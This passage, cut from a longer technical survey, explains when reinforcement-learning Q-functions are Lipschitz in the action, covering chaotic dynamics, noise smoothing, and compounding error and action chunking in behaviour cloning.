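in the action. A bounded value function is no longer enough. It has to be Lipschitz in the state, and that depends on everything that happens after the first step.

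The weaker condition also requires more data. For deterministic systems, Haußmann and colleagues average over a window of states as well as actions, so the residuals must be Lipschitz in both. The loss then shrinks like $N^{-1/(d_S+d_A+2)}$, where $d_S$ and $d_A$ are the numbers of state variables and motors. With 17 state variables and six motors, halving the loss takes about 34 million times as much data, compared with 256 times as much when the transitions have bounded densities.

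### The discount against the expansion

We can bound $L_V$ by comparing two trajectories that start a small distance apart. If each step stretches the distance by at most a factor $\kappa$, the rewards after $t$ steps differ by at most $L_r\kappa^t$ times the initial distance, and discounting multiplies this by $\gamma^t$. Summing over all steps gives $L_V \le L_r/(1-\gamma\kappa)$ if $\gamma\kappa<1$. Otherwise this argument gives no bound.

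Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010), in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, proved a version that includes the policy. They measure the distance between two state-action pairs by adding the distance between the states to the distance between the actions. In that distance the rewards have constant $L_r$, and the transitions have constant $L_p$ in the transport distance. The policy has constant $L_\pi$ as a function of the state. If $\gamma L_p(1+L_\pi)<1$, then $Q^\pi$ is Lipschitz with constant

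$$L_Q=\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma L_p(1+L_\pi)}.$$

The factor $1+L_\pi$ appears because the policy can choose different actions in two different states. These actions are at most $L_\pi$ times as far apart as the states, and both differences can move the next states apart. The proof bounds the Lipschitz constant one step at a time. If the $n$-step Q-function has constant $L_n$, the $(n+1)$-step Q-function has constant at most $L_r+\gamma L_p(1+L_\pi)L_n$. These bounds converge exactly when the condition $\gamma L_p(1+L_\pi)<1$ holds.

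The condition is restrictive. Take $L_p=1$, so that no step increases the combined distance, and $\gamma=0.9$. A policy that ignores the state gives $L_Q=10L_r$, and one with $L_\pi=0.05$ gives about $18L_r$. There is no guarantee once $L_\pi$ reaches $1/9$. With $\gamma=0.99$ this limit falls to $1/99$, so the guarantee covers only policies that barely react to the state.

Rachelson and Lagoudakis point out that a Q-function can be Lipschitz even if the condition fails. This usually happens because of feedback. For example, suppose the next state is $s+a$, the reward is $-|s|$, and the policy is $a=-s/2$, which halves the distance to zero at every step. With $\gamma=0.9$, the condition's left side is 1.35, so the condition fails. But the value function is $-|s|/(1-0.45)$, so the Q-function's Lipschitz constant in the action is only about 1.6. The theorem's bound includes the policy's reaction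 as extra expansion, although here the reaction reduces the error.

The Lipschitz bound for the optimal Q-function doesn't depend on the policy's constant, so the optimal policy may be discontinuous. This is because the best value in a state is a maximum over actions, and a maximum of functions with constant $L$ also has constant at most $L$. Zhu and Yu (2026) use this in *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* for costs with constant $L_c$ and dynamics with constant $L_f$ in the state. If $\gamma L_f<1$, their optimal Q-function has constant $L_c/(1-\gamma L_f)$ in the state. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) uses the same condition to obtain one constant for a task whose rewards and transitions drift over time.

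In a task with finitely many steps, the sum is finite even if each step expands distances, but it can be very large. *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* gives it as $L_1(1+L_2+L_2^2+\dots)$, with one term for the current step and one for each step after it. Here $L_1$ is the Lipschitz constant of the rewards and $L_2$ is that of the transitions, measured in the transport distance. If $L_2=2$ and 20 steps follow the current one, the sum is about 2.1 million times $L_1$.

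The continuous-time condition is easier to compare with real machines. *On the Stability of Lipschitz Continuous Control Problems* (Cho and Kim, 2024) states that the optimal value function is Lipschitz if the discount rate exceeds the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. If an upright pendulum one metre long with its mass at the tip is left alone, a small lean grows at a rate of about 3.1 per second, or 23-fold each second. A learner that acts 20 times a second with $\gamma=0.99$ discounts at a rate of only 0.2 per second. For the discount rate to exceed the growth rate, $\gamma$ would have to be below 0.86, and a reward one second away would then count for less than 5% of an immediate one. A controller that keeps the pendulum up stops this growth, but the condition doesn't account for the controller.

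### A system that doubles every error

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, give a system simple enough to solve by hand. The state is a number between −1 and 1. The next state is the action, clipped to that range. The cost of each step is $|s|$, and the policy is $a=\theta s$. Their analysis concerns the value as a function of the state, but since the action becomes the next state, the result carries over directly. For an action between −1 and 1, the Q-function (here an expected cost) is

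$$Q^\pi(s,a)=|s|+\gamma\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\min(\theta^t|a|,\,1)\qquad(\theta>0).$$

Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $\theta=1.05$. An action of 0 keeps the state at 0 forever. A slightly different action produces an error that grows by 5% a step, while discounting reduces its weight by 10% a step, so the discounted error is multiplied by $1.05 \times 0.9 = 0.945$ each step. The Q-function's slope at zero is therefore $0.9/(1-0.945)$, about 16, and the function is no steeper anywhere else.

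With $\theta=2$ the error doubles at every step, and the discount can't keep up. If the action is 0.000001 instead of 0, the state reaches the limit of 1 after 20 further steps. By then the discount has fallen only to 0.12, and from there on the system pays the full cost of 1 forever, which is worth $0.12\times10$. In total, this tiny change in the action raises the Q-function by about 1.2, out of a possible 9. Halving the change in the action reduces the effect on the value by only about 10%, because the error takes just one more step to reach the limit. To halve the effect, the change has to be about 96 times smaller. The function is continuous at zero, but only Hölder continuous, with exponent

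$$\frac{-\log\gamma}{\log\theta}=\frac{0.105}{0.693}\approx0.152.$$

The table gives the Lipschitz constant in the action where there is one, and otherwise the Hölder exponent at zero.

| Policy | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta=0.5$ | constant 1.6 | constant 2.0 |
| $\theta=1$ | constant 9 | constant 99 |
| $\theta=1.05$ | constant 16 | exponent 0.21 |
| $\theta=1.1$ | constant 90 | exponent 0.11 |
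| $\theta=2$ | exponent 0.15 | exponent 0.015 |

Changing only the discount factor can therefore turn a Lipschitz Q-function into one that isn't.

The policy in this example is bad because it drives the state away from the point with the lowest cost. The optimal policy always plays 0, and its Q-function is $|s|+\gamma|a|$ for actions between −1 and 1, with Lipschitz constant 0.9 in the action. So in the same system, the Q-function can change slowly with the action under one policy and very steeply under another. This matters for algorithms that train a critic on the current policy, because early in training that policy may be as bad as $\theta=2$.

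Optimal Q-functions can also fail to be Lipschitz in the action if errors can't be undone. Haußmann and colleagues give an example in which the state doubles at every step until it reaches 1 and the reward equals the state. The optimal Q-function isn't Lipschitz in the state, but it is constant in the action because the action has no effect. To make the action matter, let $s$ be the length of a crack in a beam, which doubles at every step up to a maximum of 1. The action adds a length between 0 and 1 to the crack, and the cost is $s$. The best policy never adds anything. For an undamaged beam, the optimal Q-function is the same function of the action as in the clipped system with $\theta=2$, so a first crack of length 0.000001 leads to a total cost of about 1.2.

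### Lyapunov exponents

Wang and colleagues connect this behaviour to chaos theory. The maximal Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the rate at which nearby trajectories separate, so a tiny gap grows roughly like $e^{\lambda t}$ after $t$ steps. In the clipped system, started at zero, $\lambda=\log\theta$. Assuming Lipschitz costs, dynamics and policies on a bounded set of states, they show that the policy's value function is Lipschitz at the starting state if $\lambda<-\log\gamma$. If $\lambda>-\log\gamma$, they guarantee only Hölder continuity, with exponent $-\log\gamma/\lambda$.

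The exponent comes from counting steps. Two trajectories that start a distance $\delta$ apart become as different as the bounded state set allows after about $T=\log(1/\delta)/\lambda$ steps. Until then the discounted differences in cost grow, because the expansion beats the discount, so the last ones dominate, and they are of order $\gamma^T$. From then on the costs can't differ by more than their full range, and the discounted sum of all later differences is also of order $\gamma^T$. Substituting $T$ gives

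$$\gamma^T=\delta^{-\log\gamma/\lambda}.$$

A change in the action changes the next state, and from there the same growth applies. (It also decides whether a policy copied from an expert stays close to the expert.)

For $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold $-\log\gamma$ is about 0.01 per step. A system exceeds it if small errors double in fewer than 69 steps, or about 3.4 seconds at 20 steps per second. Exceeding the threshold doesn't prove that the value function is rough, since the theorem only guarantees a minimum of smoothness. Wang and colleagues note that if the cost is the same everywhere, the value function is constant, however chaotic the system. The clipped example shows that the exponent can't be improved without further assumptions.

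That example is steep only at action zero, and its graph consists of straight pieces elsewhere. In a chaotic system, the Q-function can be steep near every action. Suppose the state is a position on a circle of circumference 1, each step doubles the position, and the cost is the distance to a fixed point 0 on the circle. The value function is then a sum of zigzags, each twice as fine as the last and $\gamma$ times as high. For $\gamma\ge1/2$ it is continuous but not differentiable at any point. If the first action chooses the position on the circle, the Q-function is just as rough in the action.

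### What the experiments measured

Wang and colleagues looked for this roughness in three standard simulated tasks: a pendulum with a motor, the acrobot (a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint) and the hopper (a one-legged jumping robot). The policies were small tanh networks with random weights. For each task they perturbed all the weights with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and measured the variance of the total cost. If the cost is Lipschitz in the weights, the variance falls at least as fast as $\sigma^2$, so its logarithm plotted against $\log\sigma$ has a slope of at least 2. If the cost has Hölder exponent $\alpha$, the slope is about $2\alpha$.

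With $\gamma=0.9$, the slope for the pendulum was 1.980, close enough to 2 to count as Lipschitz. The estimated exponent for the acrobot was 0.43, and the slope for the hopper was far below 2. Roughness increased with the discount factor. Along one line in weight space, the hopper's cost was almost a straight line for $\gamma=0.8$, uneven for 0.9, and had no visible slope for 0.99.

The evidence for Q-functions is indirect, because changing the weights changes every action along the trajectory, while the action given to a Q-function sets only the first. In both cases the mechanism is the divergence of nearby trajectories, but the exponents may differ. The policies were also untrained, and nearby trajectories may diverge more slowly for a trained hopper that keeps its balance.

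The simulations added up 1,000 steps, and a finite sum always has a finite Lipschitz constant when the dynamics and costs are Lipschitz. The measured exponents therefore describe the range of perturbations the experiment tried, not the limit of ever smaller ones. This makes little difference for a learner, because the finite constant can be enormous. In the clipped system with $\theta=2$ and $\gamma=0.9$, cutting the sum off after 1,000 steps gives a Lipschitz constant of about $10^{255}$.

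### What a fixed constant then costs

Suppose the designer caps the networks' Lipschitz constant at $L$ and the true Q-function is the one from the cracked beam. This function rises by $g(a)$ as the added crack grows from 0 to $a$, while a network in the class can rise by at most $La$. The network's error is therefore at least $(g(a)-La)/2$ at one of the two ends. The maximum of this bound over $a$ is the smallest worst-case error that any function in the class can achieve. The largest value of $g$ is 9.

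| Cap on the constant | Smallest possible worst-case error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.39 |

More data or a larger network doesn't change these numbers. Each hundredfold increase in $L$ reduces the error only by a factor of 2 to 2.3. Under the Lipschitz rate in the previous section, the data needed is proportional to $L^d$ for $d$ motors, so the same increase requires 100 times as much data with one motor, and $10^{12}$ times as much if six motors all require the higher constant.

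Haußmann and colleagues show that, with the best trade-off, the loss shrinks like $N^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$ when the residuals have Hölder exponent $\beta$ in the action. No learner can improve this exponent for all such problems. With $\beta=0.152$ and one motor, halving the loss takes about 380 times as much data, compared with 8 times in the Lipschitz case. With the same $\beta$ and six motors, it takes about three trillion times as much.

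The average error is much smaller than the worst error because the errors are confined to a narrow range of actions. With $L=100$, some function in the class matches the true Q-function except for added cracks shorter than $1/128$, and its root-mean-square error over all actions is about 0.04. It also ranks the actions correctly, with the lowest cost at 0. But it puts the cost of leaving the beam undamaged at about 4 instead of 0, and fitted Q-iteration copies that error into the targets of every state that leads there.

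The targets can also exceed the class's Lipschitz limit from one round to the next. If a network has constant $L$ in the state and each step stretches distances between states by a factor $\kappa$, Haußmann and colleagues calculate that the next target can have constant $L_r+\gamma\kappa L$. When $\gamma\kappa<1$, the designer can keep this at or below $L$ by choosing $L\ge L_r/(1-\gamma\kappa)$. Otherwise no finite $L$ guarantees that the targets stay within the limit, unless the rewards don't depend on the state.

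### Thresholds and contact

A Q-function can also jump without chaotic dynamics. Gottesman and colleagues use a swimmer on a line who starts at 0 and gets the larger of two rewards for reaching position 1. Each stroke $a$ moves the swimmer by $a-c$, where $c$ is the current. Let the strongest stroke be 0.2, the current 0.1, the reward 1 and $\gamma=0.99$. At full effort the swimmer covers 0.1 per step. From a distance of exactly 0.5 the goal is five steps away, but from slightly farther it is six, and the value drops by about 1%. The Q-function therefore jumps wherever a slightly weaker stroke adds a step to the trip. The dynamics are smooth, and the jumps come from the threshold in the reward.

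These jumps are small because the swimmer can make up the lost distance with one more stroke. Gottesman and colleagues prove a general version of this for deterministic systems with nonnegative rewards. If the agent can get from any state to any other nearby state within $k$ steps and stay close to it, the optimal values of the two states differ by at most a fraction $1-\gamma^k$ of the larger value. For $k=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, that fraction is 1%.

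The condition requires a distance between states that reflects how long it takes to get from one to the other. Two points on opposite sides of a wall are close in metres but may be many steps apart. Contact between objects separates nearby states in the same way. A gripper that closes one millimetre too far to the left may knock a glass off the table instead of lifting it. No later action can put the glass back, so the Q-function can jump by as much as the whole value of the task. A rigid collision also makes the next state jump as the action changes, so even the transport condition fails.

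Gottesman and colleagues propose a weaker measure of smoothness, the coarse-grained constant $L_\alpha$, which is the largest ratio of change in value to distance among pairs of points at least $\alpha$ apart. For a bounded function it is finite for every $\alpha>0$, even if the function jumps. In the swimmer's example with $\alpha=0.1$, two positions slightly more than 0.1 apart can have two jumps between them, so $L_\alpha$ is about 0.2, while the ordinary constant is infinite. For points a distance $d<\alpha$ apart, they bound the difference in value by $L_\alpha(d+2\alpha)$, which is at most 0.06 in this example.

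Such a guarantee can be used in a learning bound down to a certain accuracy. The window argument requires only a bound on how much the residual can change within a window of a given size, so a jump of height $J$ adds $J$ to the error at the greedy action. Adding data and narrowing the window shrink the other terms but not the $J$ term.

The coarse constant can also work better in practice. Gottesman and colleagues ran an exploration algorithm on the swimmer's task for 50 episodes, giving it different Lipschitz constants. It collected the most reward with a constant near 1, about the largest coarse slope in their version of the task. Larger constants made it explore too much.

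### Noise can restore smoothness

Since the total-variation argument requires only one noisy step, a little noise can make the Q-function Lipschitz in the action even in the worst examples. In the clipped system with $\theta=2$ and $\gamma=0.9$, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the next state before the clipping. Then $L_P$ is at most 4, the total discounted cost is at most 10, and the Q-function's Lipschitz constant in the action is at most 36. Without the noise, the Q-function is not Lipschitz in the action. The errors still double at every step, but the noise now affects the future much more than a change of 0.000001 in the action does.

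Motor noise also makes the true Q-function Lipschitz in the action. If the torque that reaches the joint is $a$ plus Gaussian noise, two nearby commands produce nearly the same distribution of torques. Nothing that happens afterwards, even a collision, can make the two distributions easier to tell apart. The noise also smooths a reward that depends on whether the actual torque exceeds a threshold. But the Lipschitz constant may be too large to be useful. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.002 newton-metres, $V_{\max}=100$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is almost 20,000 per newton-metre.

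In simulations by Gottesman and colleagues, noise with a standard deviation of 3% of the strongest stroke removed the jumps from the swimmer's value function, but the function's steepest slope remained much larger than its coarse slope. If the strongest stroke is 0.2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.006 and blurs a jump of 0.01 into a slope of roughly 0.7, while the average slope is about 0.1.

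A random policy can also smooth the Q-function if its actions affect the part of the state in which errors grow. Suppose the policy in the clipped system draws its action from a Gaussian with mean $2s$ and standard deviation 0.1. Nearby states then lead to nearly the same distribution of actions, and the Q-function's Lipschitz constant is at most about 66. In Haußmann and colleagues' doubling example, where the action has no effect, the Q-function isn't Lipschitz in the state under any policy, random or not.

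The constant grows like $1/\sigma$ as the policy's noise $\sigma$ shrinks, and standard algorithms often reduce the noise during training. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the policy draws its action from an interval whose width is one of the policy's parameters. As the width goes to zero, the cost has the same Hölder exponent in the parameters as in the deterministic case. The transport distance between the random policy and its deterministic limit shrinks in proportion to the width, so closeness in that distance doesn't make the cost Lipschitz.

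*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025) argues that steep value landscapes also make critics harder to train, because a small policy update can change the true values a lot. In its experiments on simulated robots, the plain policy-gradient method performed about as well as PPO, a popular and more elaborate algorithm, once its critic took more gradient steps per round. This result fits the paper's explanation, but a critic could need extra steps even if the values changed smoothly.

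## Why can small action errors grow large when a policy copies an expert?

Imitation learning trains a policy on an expert's demonstrations. For example, a person steers a robot arm through a task a few hundred times while a computer records each state and the action the person took. Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, uses regression to predict the action from the state, without rewards or a critic. The resulting policy then controls the arm alone. A small mistake takes the arm slightly off the expert's path, where the policy has no data, so its next mistake may be larger. Researchers call this compounding error.

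A Lipschitz condition on the action limits how much a small action error can reduce performance. But the condition must hold for the Q-function of the learned policy, which is unknown until training ends.

### From action errors to extra cost

Suppose a task lasts $H$ steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let the expert control the first $h$ steps and the learner all the others, and call the expected total cost $C_h$. Then $C_0$ is the cost of the learner alone and $C_H$ is the cost of the expert alone. The runs behind $C_{h-1}$ and $C_h$ are identical until step $h$. There, one takes the learner's action and the other the expert's, and the learner finishes both. The costs therefore differ by the gap between two values of the learner's own Q-function. Adding up these gaps over all steps gives

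$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi^*}\big[Q_h^{\hat\pi}(s_h,\hat\pi(s_h))-Q_h^{\hat\pi}(s_h,\pi^*(s_h))\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the learned policy and $\pi^*$ the expert. $Q_h^{\hat\pi}$ is the expected cost from step $h$ to the end, without discounting. This is the performance difference lemma, which Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, credit to Sham Kakade.

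All the states in the sum come from the expert's runs. If $Q_h^{\hat\pi}$ is Lipschitz in the action with constant $L$ at every step, each term is at most $L$ times the distance between the two actions, so

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le L\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s_h\sim\pi^*}\|\hat\pi(s_h)-\pi^*(s_h)\|.$$

The sum on the right is the training error, measured on fresh runs of the expert. With 100 steps, an average action error of 0.001 per step and $L=5$, the learner's total cost is at most 0.5 higher than the expert's, out of a possible 100. The bound is much better than those for fitted Q-iteration because it has no density ratio and the number of motors doesn't appear in an exponent.

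### Why not count exact matches?

A different bound needs no Lipschitz condition. If the remaining cost lies between 0 and $B$, one wrong action adds at most $B$ to the total cost. The loss is at most $B$ times the expected number of steps at which the learner's action differs from the expert's. If the learner errs in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $H$ steps and $B=H$, the bound is $\varepsilon H^2$. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) traces this quadratic growth to an analysis by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell. Such growth is tolerable for a chess program, which can often pick exactly the expert's move.

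A controller almost never picks exactly the expert's torque, and if only exact matches count, 0.5001 instead of 0.5000 is a complete mismatch. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that more data doesn't fix this in the worst case. Their learner sees the exact values of a function with Lipschitz constant 1 at $n$ random points between 0 and 1. It can predict the function elsewhere with an error of order $1/n$, but in the worst case its predictions are exactly right with probability zero. The proof builds the function from more than $n$ cosine waves with random heights. The $n$ observations can't determine all the heights, so the value at almost any new point still has a continuous distribution, and any single guess is almost surely wrong.

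Rounding the torques to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding is itself an action error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives bounds for rounded actions that don't grow exponentially with the horizon. They require stable expert trajectories and an expert policy that changes gradually with the state in total variation after rounding. The paper also shows that gradual change in the transport distance isn't enough, since a Lipschitz policy that copies a Lipschitz expert can still have errors that grow exponentially.

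### Stability makes the Q-function Lipschitz

Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong notion of stability. Run a system twice, from different starting states and with different actions. The system is stable if the effect of every difference fades at an exponential rate:

$$\|s_{t+1}-s'_{t+1}\|\le C\rho^t\|s_1-s'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\|a_k-a'_k\|,$$

with $C\ge1$ and $\rho<1$. A system that satisfies this on its own is open-loop stable. It is closed-loop stable with a given policy if the inequality holds when the policy chooses the actions and $a_k$ and $a'_k$ are extra pushes on top of them.

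If the learned policy is stable in closed loop, its Q-function is Lipschitz in the action. Change one action by $\delta$, and let the policy control all later steps. The states then differ by at most $C\delta$, $C\rho\delta$, $C\rho^2\delta$ and so on, which adds up to at most $C\delta/(1-\rho)$. If the policy has Lipschitz constant $L_\pi$ in the state, its actions differ by at most $L_\pi$ times as much. When the cost of a step changes by at most 1 per unit of change in state or action, the total cost changes by at most

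$$\frac{C}{1-\rho}(2+L_\pi)\,\delta.$$

With $C=2$, $\rho=0.9$ and $L_\pi=1$, the Lipschitz constant is at most 60, whether the task lasts 100 steps or a million.

A learner that knew the system's dynamics could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. Behaviour cloning has only recordings of the expert, so the learned policy can be unstable even if the expert's is stable and the two agree on every recorded state.

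### Two systems with the same demonstrations

Simchowitz and colleagues construct two systems that share the same demonstrations but require opposite reactions. The state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and each can be pushed. With the paper's parameter $\mu$ set to 1/4, the systems and their experts are as follows.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next $x$ without a push | $1.25x+0.375y$ | $-0.9375x+0.375y$ |
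| Next $y$ without a push | $-0.375x+0.5y$ | $0.5y$ |
| Expert's push on $x$ | $-1.25x-0.375y$ | $0.9375x-0.375y$ |
| Expert's push on $y$ | $0.375x$ | $0$ |

Both systems are open-loop stable, and each expert sets $x$ to zero in one step and halves $y$. If every demonstration starts with $x=0$, then $x$ stays at zero, and the two recordings are identical. They show how the experts react to $y$ but not to $x$.

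If the expert from A controls B, or the expert from B controls A, the size of $x$ grows by a factor of 2.1875 at every step, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after nine steps.

A compromise between the experts doesn't work either. Suppose the learner copies the reaction to $y$ that both experts share and pushes $x$ by $kx-0.375y$ for some number $k$. Then each step multiplies $x$ by $1.25+k$ in system A and by $-0.9375+k$ in system B. These multipliers differ by 2.1875 whatever $k$ is, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1, as stability requires. Even with the best choice, $k\approx-0.156$, the error grows by about 9.4% a step in both systems, or nearly 8,000-fold in 100 steps.

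Doing nothing would be safe, because both systems are stable on their own. In system A, a growing $x$ pulls $y$ down, and $y$ then pulls $x$ back. But a learner that does nothing copies the expert badly, and one that copies the expert's push of $-0.375y$ cancels the pull that kept system A stable. So even knowing one policy that has a Lipschitz Q-function in every candidate system, here doing nothing, doesn't solve the learner's problem.

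### The lower bound

With these linear systems alone, the learner could copy the reaction to $y$ exactly, and $x$ would never leave zero. The full construction therefore adds a region of starting states where the expert's first action is a nonlinear function of the state. The learner has to estimate this function from $n$ demonstrations, and the estimation error becomes an error in $x$ at the next step. Half the demonstrations start in this region. The other half start near zero with $x=0$, so the learner has to learn the reaction to $y$.

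The estimation error is of order $\varepsilon_n=n^{-s/k}$ if the function has $k$ inputs and $s$ bounded derivatives, with $s$ at least 2. A learner can achieve a training error of this order. But whichever method it uses, some system and expert in the family make the expected loss on deployment at least of the order of

$$\min\Big\{1.05^H\varepsilon_n,\;\frac1{ML^2}\Big\}.$$

Here the learned policy has Lipschitz constant $L$ in the state, and $M$ bounds its second derivatives. The factor $1.05^H$ doubles every 14 steps and is about 130 for $H=100$. When $s=k$, the learner therefore needs about 130 times as many demonstrations to cancel the growth over 100 steps.

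The cap $1/(ML^2)$ is there because a learner can avoid the instability by copying the expert less faithfully near zero. Its loss is then about $1/(ML^2)$, however many demonstrations it has. With $L=M=2$ and $\varepsilon_n=0.0001$, the growing term reaches the cap after about 146 steps, ignoring constant factors.

The theorem covers every method that learns from the demonstrations alone, including offline reinforcement learning with a known cost, as long as the policy it returns is smooth, depends only on the current state, and adds at most random noise whose distribution is the same in every state. Such noise doesn't help, because it cancels when we subtract one run from another with the same random draws, so the gap between them grows as it would without noise. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that the large loss occurs with at least a fixed probability, so it doesn't come from rare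 failures.

If the system may be unstable on its own, the growing term becomes $2^H\varepsilon_n$. Any policy, even one that remembers the whole past, can have a loss this large for some system, provided the number of state variables is large enough for the horizon.

### Does the bound apply to ReLU policies?

A policy network with bounded weights and a smooth activation such as tanh satisfies the smoothness condition but still fails, because it behaves like a linear policy close to zero, and every linear policy with the right reaction to $y$ is unstable in one of the two systems. This can happen even when the expert, the system and the policy are all smooth and Lipschitz with moderate constants.

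A ReLU policy has creases, where the second derivative doesn't exist, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. But a crease at zero doesn't help in the example. Suppose a ReLU policy pushes $x$ by $-0.375y$ plus some function of $x$ that is zero at $x=0$. Close enough to zero, this function has one slope for positive $x$ and one for negative $x$. If the multiplier of $x$ in system A exceeds 1 on either side, an error on that side grows. If it exceeds 1 on neither side, both multipliers in system B are at most $1-2.1875=-1.1875$, so the error changes sign at each step and grows by at least 18.75%. Sufficiently small errors therefore grow in one system or the other. A ReLU policy can prevent growth in both systems only for errors large enough to reach other creases.

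### Simulations of the hard system

Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on a version of system A with four state variables and slightly slower growth ($\mu=1/8$). The nonlinear part of the expert was a small random tanh network. All learners had 8,192 demonstrations and 10,000 training steps. The behaviour-cloning policy was a tanh network similar to the expert's, so its architecture suited the task. They ran each method from 80 starting states (16 for each of five training seeds) for up to 32 steps. The score was the largest value of $x$ reached so far, which is zero for the expert.

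Behaviour cloning with the usual squared-error loss had large compounding errors, which increased during training even as the error on held-out demonstrations fell. Held-out error alone was therefore a poor guide to when to stop training. Diffusion policies did better, but the best learned policies used action chunking, predicting 4 or 8 actions at once and executing them without observing the state in between. The chunked policies' errors did not grow exponentially.

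Random actions and no actions at all had larger errors at first but eventually beat every learned policy, because the system is stable when left alone. The score makes them look better than they are, though, because it ignores how badly they copy the expert in the other coordinates. The experiment shows that ordinary training can run into the problem the theorem describes, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real robots, because the system was built to be hard.

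### Policies that escape

The lower bound applies only to some kinds of policy, and Simchowitz and colleagues show how other kinds avoid it. Suppose a number $s$ becomes $\rho s+a$ or $-\rho s+a$ at each step, where $\rho>1$ is known but the sign is not. Then no smooth policy that depends only on $s$ works for both signs.

A policy that also depends on time can alternate between $a=-\rho s$ and $a=\rho s$, one of which sets $s$ to zero. If the first action is the wrong one, $s$ grows by a factor of $2\rho$, and the next action sets it to zero. A policy with memory can infer the correct sign from the first transition and then cancel $s$.

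Randomness that depends on the state also works. At each step, the policy flips a coin to choose between $\rho s$ and $-\rho s$. The probability that $s$ is still nonzero halves at every step, although a nonzero $s$ keeps growing. With $\rho=1.05$, an initial error of 0.0001 and errors capped at 1, the average error never exceeds about 0.00018. Unlike noise that is the same in every state, these coin flips don't cancel from the difference between two runs. The need for such randomness may be one reason why diffusion policies do well, even with a deterministic expert.

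A policy without memory or randomness can alternate its action by distance from zero, choosing $\rho s$ in one ring and $-\rho s$ in the next. It needs infinitely many rings that get thinner toward zero, so it isn't smooth there. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a version of this policy with a bounded Lipschitz constant solves their hard construction. The lower bound therefore needs the bound on second derivatives, because a Lipschitz condition on the policy is too weak to imply it.

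The data can also remove the problem. If the expert's states at each step have a sufficiently smooth and spread-out density, and the expert is stable in closed loop, the loss of plain behaviour cloning with a smooth policy grows only in proportion to $H$. In the two systems, the learner could see how the expert reacts to $x$ if the data included states with $x\neq0$.

### Why action chunks help

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that chunking works in every open-loop stable system if the chunks are long enough. The learner fits a Lipschitz policy together with an imagined system in which that policy is stable, though the imagined system can be wrong. The learner then produces a chunk of $\ell$ actions by running the policy for $\ell$ steps in the imagined system.

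Consider two states a distance $\delta$ apart. The imagined loop is stable, so the $k$-th actions of the two chunks differ by at most $L_\pi C\rho^{k-1}\delta$. The real system then forgets both the initial gap and these differences, and after the chunk the gap is at most

$$\big(C\rho^\ell+\ell\,C^2L_\pi\rho^{\ell-1}\big)\,\delta.$$

With $C=2$ and $L_\pi=1$, the factor in front of $\delta$ drops below 1 at $\ell=6$ if $\rho=0.5$, and at $\ell=52$ if $\rho=0.9$. Errors then shrink from one chunk to the next, and the total squared deviation from the expert is at most a constant, independent of the horizon, times the squared training error. But executing 52 actions without new observations is risky for a robot that may bump into something, so the guarantee is most useful for systems in which the effects of past errors fade quickly.

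In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, success rose sharply when policies executed slightly longer chunks of actions. Predicting long chunks but executing only the first action didn't give the same benefit. The robot received target positions, and a fast low-level controller tracked them, which makes the system open-loop stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that isn't open-loop stable, chunking severely hurt performance.

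*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) offers a competing explanation, arguing that chunking helps mainly because the policy bases its later actions on an earlier state. Fewer errors have built up by that state, so it is closer to the expert's data and the prediction can be more accurate. This argument also needs smooth dynamics. To examine the stability explanation, *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) perturbs an action by the policy's typical error and measures, state by state, whether the effect fades when the later actions are fixed. It then repeats the measurement with a policy that replans at every step.

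### Adding noise to the demonstrations

For systems that aren't open-loop stable, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the actions that the robot executes during the expert's demonstrations, but record the actions that the expert intended. The noise pushes the robot off course in the same directions as the learner's own action errors would, so the recording includes the expert's corrections. With half noisy and half clean demonstrations, the squared deviation is at most on the order of $H/\sigma^2$ times the squared training error, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. This bound requires a smooth system, smooth policies, a stable expert and noise that isn't too large.

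On HalfCheetah, adding enough noise to the expert's actions worked about as well as DAgger, which repeatedly asks the expert what to do in states the learner has reached. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones was catastrophic at high noise levels.

*Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) uses noise to make the Q-function Lipschitz. If both the expert and the learner act with noise, a bounded Q-function becomes smooth in the intended action, as with motor noise earlier. The paper's bound therefore needs no Lipschitz condition on the system or the policies, but it compares the learner with the noisy expert, who may perform worse than the original.

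### Is the Lipschitz assumption too coarse?

Simchowitz and colleagues conclude that uniform Lipschitz continuity of Q-functions can be "too coarse" an assumption for control. Their example uses two stable linear systems, each with an expert that is stable in that system. The experts' Q-functions have moderate Lipschitz constants, but the constant of the learner's Q-function can grow exponentially with the horizon, and the learner can't tell from its data whether it will. The reasonable assumption that all the relevant Q-functions share a moderate constant can therefore fail.

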